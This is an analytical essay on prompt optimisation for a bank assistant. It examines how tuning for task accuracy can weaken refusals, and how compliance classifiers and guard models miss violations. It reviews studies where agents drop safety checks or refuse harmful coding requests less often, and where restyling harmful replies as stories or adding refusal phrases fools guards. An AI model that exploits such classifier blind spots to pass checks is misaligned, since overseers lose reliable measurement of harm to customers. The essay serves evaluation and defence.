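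The test rejected two other clauses that would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%, and a separate filter had already blocked four proposals because their wording weakened safety. The unsafe rate was measured on about 90 requests, so 2.2% is only two unsafe replies, and the two rejected clauses may have been harmless. Still, scoring only helpfulness would not have shown whether they were.

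### Precautions that the search set makes unnecessary

An assistant may also have to take steps that protect someone, such as confirming a customer's identity before unblocking a card. If every ticket in the search set came from a genuine customer, that step makes the conversation longer without ever changing the outcome, so a search would probably remove it.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports a very similar result in a game for two AI agents. Each agent chooses from a list of options whose values it can see, but one option is unsafe and only the other agent can look up which. An agent that does the lookup can then post a warning, but it loses 0.10 points and gives up an easy reward. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option. GEPA tuned the prompt for the game's overall score, half of which came from team success. For the model Muse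 Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of safety lookups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The tuned agents did not need to look anything up, because the option with the highest visible value was the unsafe one in every game of the search set. When Malenfant removed this pattern, team success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. Malenfant had planted the pattern and explicitly penalised each lookup, so the experiment shows that GEPA can find such a shortcut but not how often one exists in real data. Real data can contain a similar pattern by accident, for example when a bank's old tickets include no fraud.

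### When more than the wording changes

Refusal rates change much more in agents that keep learning from their own work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B do ordinary software repairs for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. Its weights stayed fixed and only the text in front of each request changed, much as in prompt tuning. Without the notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding a line that told the model to treat the notes as reference material raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

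This is probably the best evidence that harmless text gathered to improve task performance can weaken refusals. But it comes from one model and one note-taking method, and no optimiser compared prompts by score.

Shao and colleagues also tested AFlow, which searches over workflows (sequences of model calls and the code connecting them). They ran it for 20 rounds on a benchmark of programming problems, starting from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. The refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the final workflow looked innocuous. It generates three answers and picks one. They traced the drop to the picking step, which tends to favour the more detailed answer. In one example, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

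A rough calculation suggests that refusals can fall this far with little change to the wording. If a single answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time and the picking step always prefers an answer to a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. If the attempts were independent, that would happen 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The match must be partly luck, because a model tends to refuse the same requests every time, which would make three refusals together more common. Adding a safety instruction to the picking step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

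Two other studies suggest the same but are further from the bank's situation. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents save procedures from past tasks and reuse them. Across 21 combinations of agent and method, completion of harmless tasks rose in 15 and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17. However, some of the past tasks were malicious, so the agents had unsafe procedures to learn from. *HarnessRisk* (2026) compared three harnesses, the software that wraps a model and turns it into an agent. Between 38% and 59% of runs completed the task unsafely, depending on the harness, so the choice of harness can matter a good deal for safety.

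### MoMHa: searching for accuracy, safety and low cost together

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, a study from Adobe Research, searched over whole harnesses. The search could rewrite the prompts, change how many model calls to make and alter the code that reads the answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote each new harness after reading the code, scores and records of earlier ones. The search ranked harnesses by

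R = accuracy + λₛ · safety − λₜ · tokens,

with λₛ = 1, so that a point of safety counts as much as a point of accuracy, and λₜ small enough that saving 1,000 tokens is worth one point of accuracy.

Each task area, or domain, had its own search. Seven domains tested capabilities such as coding, mathematics and database queries, each with 50 examples for the search and 50 others for the final test. Three more used U-SafeBench, a benchmark in which the safety of a request depends on the user's circumstances. For example, a request to buy a bottle of tequila is unsafe from a user with hepatitis but safe from an ordinary member of the public.

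Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each reply as a refusal, compliance or partial compliance. The safety score was a balanced score over the unsafe and the harmless requests.

Mukherjee and Tanjim ran the search with Claude Haiku 4.5, then ran the finished harnesses on 12 models and averaged the results. Their main comparison is between a joint search for accuracy and safety and an accuracy-only search over the same kind of code. They report a safety score of 0.781 for the joint search and 0.569 for the accuracy-only search. Average accuracy on the capability domains was also higher for the joint search, at 0.539 compared with 0.478. Taken at face value, leaving safety out of the search lowered the safety score by 21 points and did not improve accuracy.

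According to an appendix, however, the accuracy-only system did no searching on the three safety domains, and Mukherjee and Tanjim used a hand-written baseline harness instead. The 0.569 therefore measures how a simple harness handles these requests, not the effect of tuning for accuracy.

The safety and accuracy figures also come from different harnesses, because each domain had its own. Nobody tested whether the harness that got better at database queries also got worse at refusing. The accuracy gain is uncertain too. The per-domain accuracies in the appendix average 50.7% for the accuracy-only system and 54.6% for the joint one, a gain of 3.9 points instead of 6.1. The joint system was about 12 points worse on two of the seven domains.

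The ablations, which are reruns with one part of the system removed, are more informative about the joint search itself.

| Version of the search | Safety | Capability accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint search | 0.781 | 0.539 |
| Without the safety guidance | 0.716 | 0.528 |
| Without the token term | 0.748 | 0.512 |
| With a single total score as feedback | 0.754 | 0.539 |
| Accuracy and safety first, tokens afterwards | 0.735 | 0.520 |

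The safety guidance is a file of instructions for each domain that the coding agent reads before writing a harness. Removing it had the largest effect on safety and barely changed accuracy. But the safety score stayed in the objective, so this version shows the value of giving the optimiser good instructions. None of the versions in the table removes safety from the score, so the table doesn't test accuracy-only tuning.

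The results may also vary a lot from one search to the next. Mukherjee and Tanjim report no repeated searches, but they tried different models for writing the harnesses. On the U-SafeBench domain about illegal activities, the joint score, which combines accuracy, safety and token use, ranged from 0.530 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.953 with Llama 3.3 70B. On the domain about physical harm, emptying both the safety guidance and the file of suggested strategies raised the joint score from 0.712 to 0.855, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that safety guidance helps. When scores vary this much, a gap of 0.065 between two versions is weak evidence that one is better.

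The published error bars reflect differences between the 12 models, so they can't be used to judge how much results vary between searches. They are also too narrow, because Mukherjee and Tanjim divide the spread across models by the square root of the number of model-example pairs (about 600). Dividing by the square root of the number of models would make the bars about seven times wider.

A second judge, GPT-5.4, disagreed with the first on only 8% to 12% of replies, so the safety score does not depend on one judge's quirks. But both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes.

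The prompt that the joint search selected for the safety domains puts the user's profile before the request and tells the model to check first whether the profile makes the request illegal or unethical. It did better than a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, on both the unsafe and the harmless requests. That looks like better discriminability (d′), not just a lower threshold for refusing.

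### Fine-tuning on harmless data as an analogy

Researchers have studied the same question more thoroughly for fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. The models had complied with almost no harmful requests before fine-tuning, but afterwards they complied with up to 85.7% of them, while their accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Harmful compliance rose by a similar amount whether the researchers picked the examples at random or picked those least in conflict with the safety training.

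The models could still recognise harmful requests. They kept their internal signal for refusing, but a stronger signal for complying now overrode it. Starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved harmful compliance without further training. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, also found that fine-tuning displaced the internal structure behind refusals, though that experiment used ten harmful examples.

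Prompt tuning leaves the weights unchanged, so the same mechanism cannot apply. The analogy supports only the more general point that a developer can weaken refusals with harmless data and see little sign of it in the task score.

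## What a compliance classifier measures and where it errs

Refusals can weaken without lowering the task score, so the bank has to measure compliance separately, as the share of exchanges that a compliance classifier flags. That share depends on how the assistant behaves, how the bank sets up the classifier, and what errors the classifier makes. These errors are common enough that a prompt can get a better compliance score than another even if the assistant breaks the rules more often with it.

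### Choices behind the score

The policy a guard model learned in training is rarely the one a developer wants to enforce. *HaloGuard 2.0* presents a small open guard model whose policy treats a rude reply as safe if it gives no help with anything harmful. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of the guard, and attributed 18.1% to a difference in policy and 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks. They judged by their own policy, which probably favours their guard. Still, any published error rate probably includes some disagreement of this kind.

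The bank can instead write its own rule into the classifier's input. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply such policies, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies of about 20 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly which rules were violated in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policies also relied on invented concepts. Exact match is a strict measure, since a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time would get all 20 right only about 54% of the time. The drop caused by exceptions is the more relevant result for a bank with one ban, because that ban surely has exceptions, such as permission to explain how a savings account works.

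The classifier can receive the customer's message, the assistant's reply, or both. In prompt tuning, only the reply changes between candidate prompts, so a classifier that labels only the customer's message would give every prompt the same score. Many published comparisons of guard models nevertheless test only requests. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, used 7,232 user prompts and left the slot for the assistant's reply empty. Its rankings are therefore little help to a bank that wants to grade replies. Such tests can be misleading even for filtering requests, because monitors catch the requests that a model would refuse anyway 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as those it would answer, according to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026).

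A classifier that is given the reply may still base its label on the request. Lenin and colleagues tested this with 332 pairs of replies, each pairing a safe reply with one to the same request that turns harmful partway through. The first version of their guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged the safe reply alone. They concluded that the guard was judging the request. In its training data, 97.8% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first word, so training did little to teach it where harm begins. They then trained a copy further on safe and harmful replies to the same request and averaged the two models, which improved the guard considerably. The bank could run the same test with little effort by writing a refusal and a piece of investment advice for each of 50 tickets.

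The developer also chooses the threshold for a violation, and a lower one catches more violations but flags more clean replies. Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose mode. *RealGuard* (2026) gives both modes' F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 69.9 in strict mode and 64.3 in loose mode on SafeRLHF, a collection of replies with safety labels. On replies to the XSTest prompts, loose mode scored slightly higher, 92.4 to 91.6.

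The instructions around the text also affect accuracy, at least for some models. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran five guard models with seven prompt templates each. Accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% for the smallest ShieldGemma but varied by only one point for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. One of NVIDIA's guard models gave answers that Young's software could not interpret in 13% to 21% of cases. A developer has to decide whether to count those answers as violations, and that choice affects the score.

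### From the true rate to the measured rate

Once the bank has fixed these choices, two numbers describe the classifier's errors. Write v for the true share of replies that violate the policy, s for the share of violations that the classifier catches, and t for the share of clean replies that it passes. Statisticians call s the sensitivity and t the specificity. Then

measured violation rate = v·s + (1 − v)(1 − t).

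The first term represents the violations the classifier catches, and the second represents the clean replies it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relation for LLM judges.

When violations are rare, the second term dominates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in a thousand violates a policy, and the labeller wrongly flags one clean item in a thousand, about half of all flags are false. The bank is in a similar situation if it scores prompts on ordinary tickets. Suppose again that one ticket in a hundred asks for investment advice, and that the bank has a good classifier, with s = 0.9 and t = 0.98. A prompt that never gives the advice would have a measured violation rate of 2.0%, and one that always gives it would have a rate of 2.9%, a difference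 of less than one percentage point. The bank would do much better to collect tickets that ask for advice and measure the violation rate on those alone.

### Error rates of current classifiers

The values 0.9 and 0.98 are generous. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. The last column of the table below applies the formula to each classifier's error rates for a prompt whose true violation rate is 6%.

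| Classifier | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Measured rate if the true rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 14.0% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 17.7% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 85.3% |

The same prompt could therefore have a measured violation rate anywhere from 6.6% to 85.3% depending on the classifier, so rates from different classifiers are not comparable. ShieldGemma comes closest to the true rate, although it misses half of the harmful items, because its misses and false flags nearly cancel out. How closely they cancel depends on the true rate, and at a true rate of 20%, ShieldGemma would measure only 13.0%.

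Hu's benchmarks include moral judgements and offensive statements that some guards were never meant to cover, so the miss rates partly reflect differences in policy. Most of the items are also requests or single statements, whereas prompt tuning needs guards to classify replies. Miss rates on replies are no better. *RealGuard* reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of harmful replies across several benchmarks and Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5%. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), five other guards caught between 65% and 76% of the 282 harmful replies in WildGuardTest. That paper also shows that adding a refusal phrase to a harmful reply can make many guards classify it as safe.

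The most recent of these guards, HaloGuard 2.0, missed 19.5% of harmful replies and flagged 14.3% of safe ones, pooled over 12,347 replies from six benchmarks. On WildGuardTest it missed 30.1% of harmful replies. These figures probably overstate its accuracy. Lenin and colleagues kept the benchmark replies themselves out of the training data, but they built the second round of that data from the kinds of error the guard had made, including its errors on those same six benchmarks.

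To test guards on material unlike their training data, Young compared ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The new prompts mostly present harmful requests as business or research questions. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and WildGuard's fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

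Part of the drop comes from how Young built the comparison. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, against 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that passes almost everything loses accuracy on the new set without getting any worse at detecting harm. Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, fell from 51.1% to 24.8% in this way. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% overall, so its drop is largely a real decline in detection. Some labels also look doubtful. One of Young's examples of a harmful prompt that guards miss asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. The prompts are all requests, so the figures show how badly a guard can fail on unfamiliar text but give no estimate of s for replies.

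Business rules such as the bank's are also unfamiliar material. The smallest Qwen3Guard averages an F1 score of 81.3 on the six benchmarks of replies in the HaloGuard comparison. *UniGuard* (2026) reports 56.7 for the same model on DynaBench, which tests conversations against rules written by a developer, such as a ban on emojis. The model scored below 10 on two benchmarks further from ordinary safety classification. Larger guards may do better, but a developer cannot assume that a guard with good published scores will apply a new rule well.

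Specialised safety judges also have trouble with text from jailbreak attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs that four models had produced under jailbreak attempts. On a balanced subset, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Their accuracy depended on which model had written the text. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and on 58% of Gemma 27B's. Moving the threshold did not help, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful outputs from harmless ones. The sample makes the judges look worse than they would on everyday replies, since it includes only outputs that another automated judge had already called harmful. But the variation between models still matters for tuning, because every candidate prompt slightly changes how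 the assistant writes.

### How a worse prompt can get the better score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank compares two prompts on tickets that ask for investment advice. With prompt A, the assistant gives the banned advice 6% of the time, and the classifier catches 90% of those violations. With prompt B, the assistant gives it 10% of the time but puts it inside friendly stories about other savers, and the classifier catches only half of the violations. The classifier passes 98% of compliant replies for both prompts.

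| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate (v) | 6% | 10% |
| Share of violations caught (s) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Violations caught, as a share of all replies | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Clean replies flagged, as a share of all replies | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Measured violation rate | 7.3% | 6.8% |

Prompt B gets the better score even though it breaks the rule more often. With equal t, the ranking reverses whenever v(s + t − 1) is smaller for the worse prompt. Here, that happens when the classifier catches less than about 55% of B's violations. A change in t also distorts the comparison. If a third prompt added a careful paragraph about investment risk to every reply and t fell from 0.98 to 0.95, the classifier would report a true violation rate of 6% as 10.1%.

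The best evidence that style alone can lower s comes from *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model rewrote 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news copy and storytelling. A human annotator's labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels almost perfectly, so the rewriting had not changed which replies were harmful. In the storytelling style, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before, although it flagged more harmless replies. Bullet points made almost no difference to any of the four classifiers.

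The largest of these shifts is smaller than the invented example's rise in miss rate from 10% to 50%, but it would still be enough to reverse closer comparisons. With the HarmBench classifier's miss rates and t = 0.98, a storytelling prompt with a true violation rate of up to 8.3% would have a lower measured rate than a plain prompt with a true rate of 6%. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because the test included only 50 harmful replies. But an optimiser tries many prompts, so even if only an occasional style lowers s, the prompt it selects could use that style.

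The formula can be turned around to estimate the true rate:

v = (measured rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), which works only if s and t are right for the replies being measured. If the bank measures s = 0.9 and t = 0.98 on prompt A's replies and uses them for both prompts, the estimates are 6.0% for A and 5.5% for B, so the ranking is still wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term "judge invariance" for the assumption behind such reuse. With B's own value of s, the estimate for B is the correct 10%, but the denominator falls from 0.88 to 0.48, so any error in the measured rate roughly doubles in the estimate.

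To estimate s for a new prompt, people have to read replies that the classifier has passed. In the example, about five of every 100 passed replies from prompt B would be violations, and fewer than one of every 100 from prompt A. The amount of reading is modest for two finalists, but not for every candidate in a search.

*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the boundaries set for them. Automatic checks identify the violations that software can verify, and a language-model judge reviews the remaining runs. The study reports the verified violations as a lower bound and treats the corrected rate as a side calculation, because the error rates used for the correction come from a small pilot audit. The bank could likewise search replies for fund names before using a classifier.

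A measured rate of zero is particularly easy to misread. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored live transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no correction can recover the true rate from that result. For example, if 5% of replies break the ban and the classifier catches a fifth of those and never flags a clean reply, it has more than a one-in-three chance of flagging nothing in a test of 100 replies.

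### One classifier as both filter and judge

The bank might use the same classifier to filter replies in deployment and to score prompts. If it scores replies after filtering, the measured violation rate should be zero for any prompt, because the filter has already replaced every reply the classifier would flag. With the invented numbers, both prompts would score perfectly, but customers would still receive forbidden advice that the classifier missed in 0.6% of replies under prompt A and 5.0% under prompt B.

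Abdulkadir (2025) used this arrangement in a small master's project, *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*. The project gave the open model Mistral-7B four optional safety snippets in its system prompt, two against jailbreaks and two against writing malware. An optional classifier filter could replace a reply with a canned refusal. Each snippet could be on or off, and the filter had three modes (none, "mild" and "strict"), which made 48 settings. Abdulkadir ran each setting on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 benign requests, and used the same classifier to count harmful replies.

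| Setting | Malware flagged | Jailbreak flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No snippets, no filter | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| No snippets, mild filter | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| No snippets, strict filter | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Average over snippets, no filter | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Average over snippets, mild filter | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Average over snippets, strict filter | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

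In Abdulkadir's full results, which omit one strict setting, the snippets had little effect on attacks on average, while the mild filter reduced them modestly.

Abdulkadir then searched the same 48 settings with Optuna, a standard tuning program. It found settings about as good as the best in the full grid after generating 720 replies, plus 750 to re-score five finalists, compared with 7,200 for the grid. Whether the scores reflect safe behaviour still depends on the classifier.

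The strict filter is more lenient than the mild one. It replaces a reply only when the classifier's probability of harm reaches 0.8, while the mild filter does so at 0.5. The strict results therefore fall, on average, between those of the mild filter and no filter. The one low strict result, 0.38 for malware without snippets, is three replies out of 50 below the mild result and could easily be chance.

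The mild filter replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or more with a canned refusal, yet the same classifier still flagged 90% of the jailbreak exchanges. The paper does not specify the cut-off for counting a reply as harmful. If it was 0.5 or higher, all the remaining flags must have fallen on canned refusals, which contain nothing harmful. The classifier scores the request and the reply together, so its scores probably depended mostly on the request. This is an inference, since Abdulkadir does not report how the classifier scored individual refusals.

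Two other observations support this explanation. With the mild filter, the jailbreak rate was exactly 0.90 for 14 of the 16 snippet combinations and 0.88 for the other two, as expected if the rate depended on the 50 fixed prompts and hardly at all on the replies. HaloGuard's first version also had the same fault. However, the classifier's name suggests that it was trained on WildGuardMix, where, according to Feng and colleagues, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled "unharmful". A classifier trained on those labels should pass a refusal, but this one may have been trained on the dataset's separate labels for requests instead.

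The benign figures can also improve while over-refusal gets worse. Abdulkadir uses the share of benign requests that end in a flagged reply as a proxy for over-refusal, and the mild filter, which replaces replies with refusals, cut that share from 0.42 to 0.22. If the cut-off was 0.5, the filter probably refused around 21 of the 50 harmless requests, and the share fell because the classifier did not flag all of those refusals. At the bank, the customer comparing savings accounts would be turned away and the measured result would improve.

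Abdulkadir acknowledges that using one classifier in both roles makes the filter and the metrics share blind spots, and recommends separate models or human evaluation. A separate judge might catch some of what the filter misses, but the two could still make many of the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on several kinds of harmful request but were consistently wrong according to the human labels.

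## Ways to combine accuracy and compliance in one search

Suppose the bank has measured its compliance classifier's errors and can accept them. Each candidate prompt π has two scores between 0 and 1. A(π) is the share of ordinary tickets that the assistant resolves, and S(π) is the share of tickets asking for investment advice on which the classifier finds no violation. When one prompt scores higher on accuracy and another on compliance, the optimiser needs a rule for choosing between them. Developers mostly use one of four methods, each of which requires a different decision before the search starts.

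| Method | Rule | What the developer decides in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w·A(π) + (1 − w)·S(π) | The weight w |
| Alternation | Maximise A(π) over rewrites of the current prompts, then S(π) over rewrites of the results, and so on | The order, when to switch, and how far one score may fall while the other improves |
| Threshold | Maximise A(π) subject to S(π) ≥ τ | The lowest acceptable compliance, τ |
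| Pareto front | Keep every π for which no other candidate is at least as good on both scores and better on one | Nothing about the trade-off, but somebody has to pick a prompt at the end |

### What each decision involves

In a weighted sum, the weight w on accuracy sets how many points of compliance one point of accuracy is worth. With w = 0.5, the two count equally, as in Mukherjee and Tanjim's joint search. With w = 0.8, one point of accuracy is worth four points of compliance.

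The bank could work out its weight from costs. Suppose again that one ticket in a hundred asks for investment advice, and that giving the advice is 20 times as bad as leaving an ordinary ticket unresolved. The expected cost per ticket is then

0.99 · (1 − A) + 0.01 · 20 · (1 − S),

so accuracy gets a weight of 0.99 and compliance a weight of 0.20. Rescaled to add up to 1, that gives w ≈ 0.83. If the bank thinks the advice is 500 times as bad, w falls to about 0.17. Few banks could say with confidence which of these ratios is right, and the choice matters a great deal. AWS's *Advanced topics and strategies*, a guide to the prompt optimiser in Amazon's Bedrock service, advises developers to weight objectives by importance to the user and not by frequency in the dataset. The cost formula fits this advice, because the 0.01 in it is the frequency of advice requests among real customers. The bank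 can put as many such tickets in the search set as it likes.

A threshold is a number that a compliance officer is more likely to have an opinion about, such as "at least 95% of advice requests handled within the rules". However, a prompt just under the limit gets no credit for its accuracy, and a prompt well above it gets no extra credit for the margin. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses a threshold to tune the prompts of guardrails themselves. An AI agent rewrote the prompts to maximise balanced accuracy while keeping the share of harmless items flagged to at most 1%.

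A search can alternate between rewriting the prompt for accuracy and rewriting it for compliance, without the developer explicitly weighting one against the other. But a rewrite for accuracy can undo the previous rewrite for compliance, so the developer still has to decide how much loss is tolerable.

A search can keep the whole Pareto front so that the developer chooses a balance of accuracy and compliance after seeing the options. *MOAE* (2026), a method for improving agents, keeps every candidate that no other beats and applies the developer's preference only at deployment. This suits a bank whose managers disagree about how much accuracy to give up for compliance, since they can compare actual prompts instead of debating a hypothetical weight.

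### Survival of the Safest

In an early paper on the idea, *Survival of the Safest*, Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024) at the software company Intuit defined the best secure prompt as the one that maximises a weighted sum of task accuracy and a security score. They described their method, SoS, as the first to build safety into prompt optimisation. SoS combines the weighted sum with alternation between the two objectives.

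The search starts from a simple prompt, which a language model paraphrases into 50 variants. SoS scores each variant on 50 task examples and 60 harmful questions from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. MD-Judge, a guard model built on Mistral-7B, supplies the security score. About 15 prompts go on to the next stage.

SoS then rewrites the surviving prompts. One model call suggests an improvement based on the failed cases, and another writes the new prompt. This step has separate versions for accuracy and security. The security version includes hints, such as to describe the task in detail and restrict the input and output format, and it counts a canned refusal as a success. SoS repeats the rewriting for one objective until the gain in the weighted score drops to 0.01 or less, then switches to the other. Finally, it merges pairs of prompts into new ones and ranks the pool by weighted score.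 A full run takes about 12,000 model calls.

After each stage, a selection step discards prompts that are not "locally optimal". A prompt p is locally optimal for security if

S(p) ≥ S(p′) for every candidate p′ with |A(p′) − A(p)| < δ,

and the definition for accuracy swaps the two scores. Sinha and colleagues set δ to 0.00001. Accuracy on 50 examples moves in steps of 0.02, so in practice the rule compares only prompts with identical accuracy. A prompt can survive even if another beats it on both scores, as long as no prompt with the same accuracy is more secure. Every prompt on the measured Pareto front survives too. SoS therefore keeps the front, plus some weaker prompts, although Sinha and colleagues present it as a cheaper alternative to Pareto methods. The real expense is in scoring the prompts. Comparing their scores afterwards costs almost nothing.

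They also compared three strategies for combining the objectives on an animal classification task, averaging the scores of all the prompts collected along the way. Working on one objective until it stopped improving, then switching to the other, gave an average security of 0.785. Tuning for each objective separately and then merging the prompts gave 0.407, and switching after every rewrite gave 0.046. The last strategy had an average accuracy of 0.987, so its accuracy rewrites probably undid the security gains.

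This comparison is weaker than it looks. A pool's average is a poor guide to its best prompt, and scores in the pool behind the 0.785 varied widely (variance 0.146, standard deviation about 0.38). The pool's published average accuracy of 0.968 may also be a misprint, because the four scores that Sinha and colleagues give for other weights lie on a straight line that reaches only about 0.90 when all the weight is on accuracy. If 0.90 is right, the extra security lowered the pool's average accuracy by more than eight points.

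### What SoS found, and a mislabelled weight

The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo on six small tasks. Each task had 50 test examples, and all six shared 150 SALAD-Bench questions for testing security, spread evenly over six categories of harm. On three of the tasks, Sinha and colleagues compared SoS with four optimisers that had tuned for accuracy alone. The security of these accuracy-only prompts ranged from 0.30 for APE on orthography analysis, a spelling task, to 1.00 for PromptBreeder on sentiment analysis and APE on the animal task. The study did not report the security of the untuned prompts, so it can't show whether tuning lowered security. But the results show that a developer who tunes for accuracy alone has little idea how secure the resulting prompt will be.

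Sinha and colleagues run SoS with three settings of a weight α, which they describe as the weight on security, but it is almost certainly the weight on accuracy. On the orthography task, the prompt selected with α = 1.0 had an accuracy of 0.71 and a security of 0.440, while the one selected with α = 0.0 had an accuracy of 0.61 and a security of 0.933. A search that optimized only security would not choose the first prompt over the second. On the animal task, α = 1.0 also gave higher accuracy and lower security, though only slightly. The published conference version has the same mismatch between description and results. Someone who followed the description and set α = 1.0 to maximize security would get the least secure prompt.

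### Choosing from the orthography prompts

The orthography results show how the methods can pick different prompts from the same pool. The table lists four of the prompts SoS ranked highest with equal weights, the SoS prompt for α = 1.0, and the prompt from PhaseEvo, an accuracy-only optimiser. The last column gives the range of accuracy weights w for which each prompt has the highest weighted sum.

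| Prompt | Accuracy | Security | Wins when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoS, rank 1 | 0.61 | 0.933 | below 0.52 |
| SoS, rank 2 | 0.64 | 0.900 | 0.52 to 0.65 |
| SoS, rank 3 | 0.68 | 0.827 | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| SoS, rank 4 | 0.69 | 0.800 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| SoS, α = 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.440 | never |
| PhaseEvo | 0.72 | 0.407 | above 0.93 |

The limits come from setting two weighted sums equal. PhaseEvo's prompt scores 0.03 higher on accuracy and 0.393 lower on security than SoS's rank 4 prompt, so its weighted sum is higher when 0.03·w > 0.393·(1 − w), or w > 0.929, where w is the weight on accuracy. At that weight, one point of accuracy counts as much as about 13 points of security. The bank would pick the rank 4 prompt with its weight of 0.83 and the rank 1 prompt with its weight of 0.17.

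None of the six prompts beats another on both scores, so all six are on the Pareto front. Yet no weighting selects the α = 1.0 prompt. At w = 0.93, its weighted sum is 0.691, while SoS's rank 4 and PhaseEvo both score 0.698. Rank 4 scores higher than it at any lower weight, and PhaseEvo does at any higher one. A weighted sum can only select prompts on the outer edge of a graph of accuracy against security, and the α = 1.0 prompt lies inside the straight line between rank 4 and PhaseEvo.

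This example depends on which prompts are in the pool. The accuracy-only optimiser PromptBreeder found a prompt at (0.71, 0.63), with the same accuracy as the α = 1.0 prompt and much better security. If the developer adds it to the pool, the α = 1.0 prompt drops off the front, and PhaseEvo wins only when w exceeds about 0.96. Colour reasoning, another SoS task, provides an example that needs no outside prompts. One of its top five prompts, at (0.911, 0.933), is on the front, but at every weighting at least one of its neighbours, at (0.903, 0.980) and (0.927, 0.927), outscores it.

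A threshold can select such prompts. Setting τ = 0.9 selects the rank 2 orthography prompt, the more accurate of the two that qualify. Setting τ = 0.8 selects rank 4, and τ = 0.44 selects the α = 1.0 prompt that no weight could select. A developer can trace the whole front by lowering the threshold step by step, although Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* warns that this may take a separate experiment at each level.

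Fifty test items are far too few to separate neighbouring prompts. An accuracy of 0.64 measured on 50 items has a standard error of about 0.07, and the gap between rank 1 and rank 2 is only 0.03. Detecting a true gap of that size 80% of the time would take about 4,100 items per prompt if each prompt had its own items, and somewhat fewer if both answered the same ones. The test may have been larger than Sinha and colleagues say, because a single run of 50 items cannot produce a score of 0.61 (30 correct answers give 0.60 and 31 give 0.62). The score may combine two runs or come from 100 items, but even then the standard error would be about 0.05.

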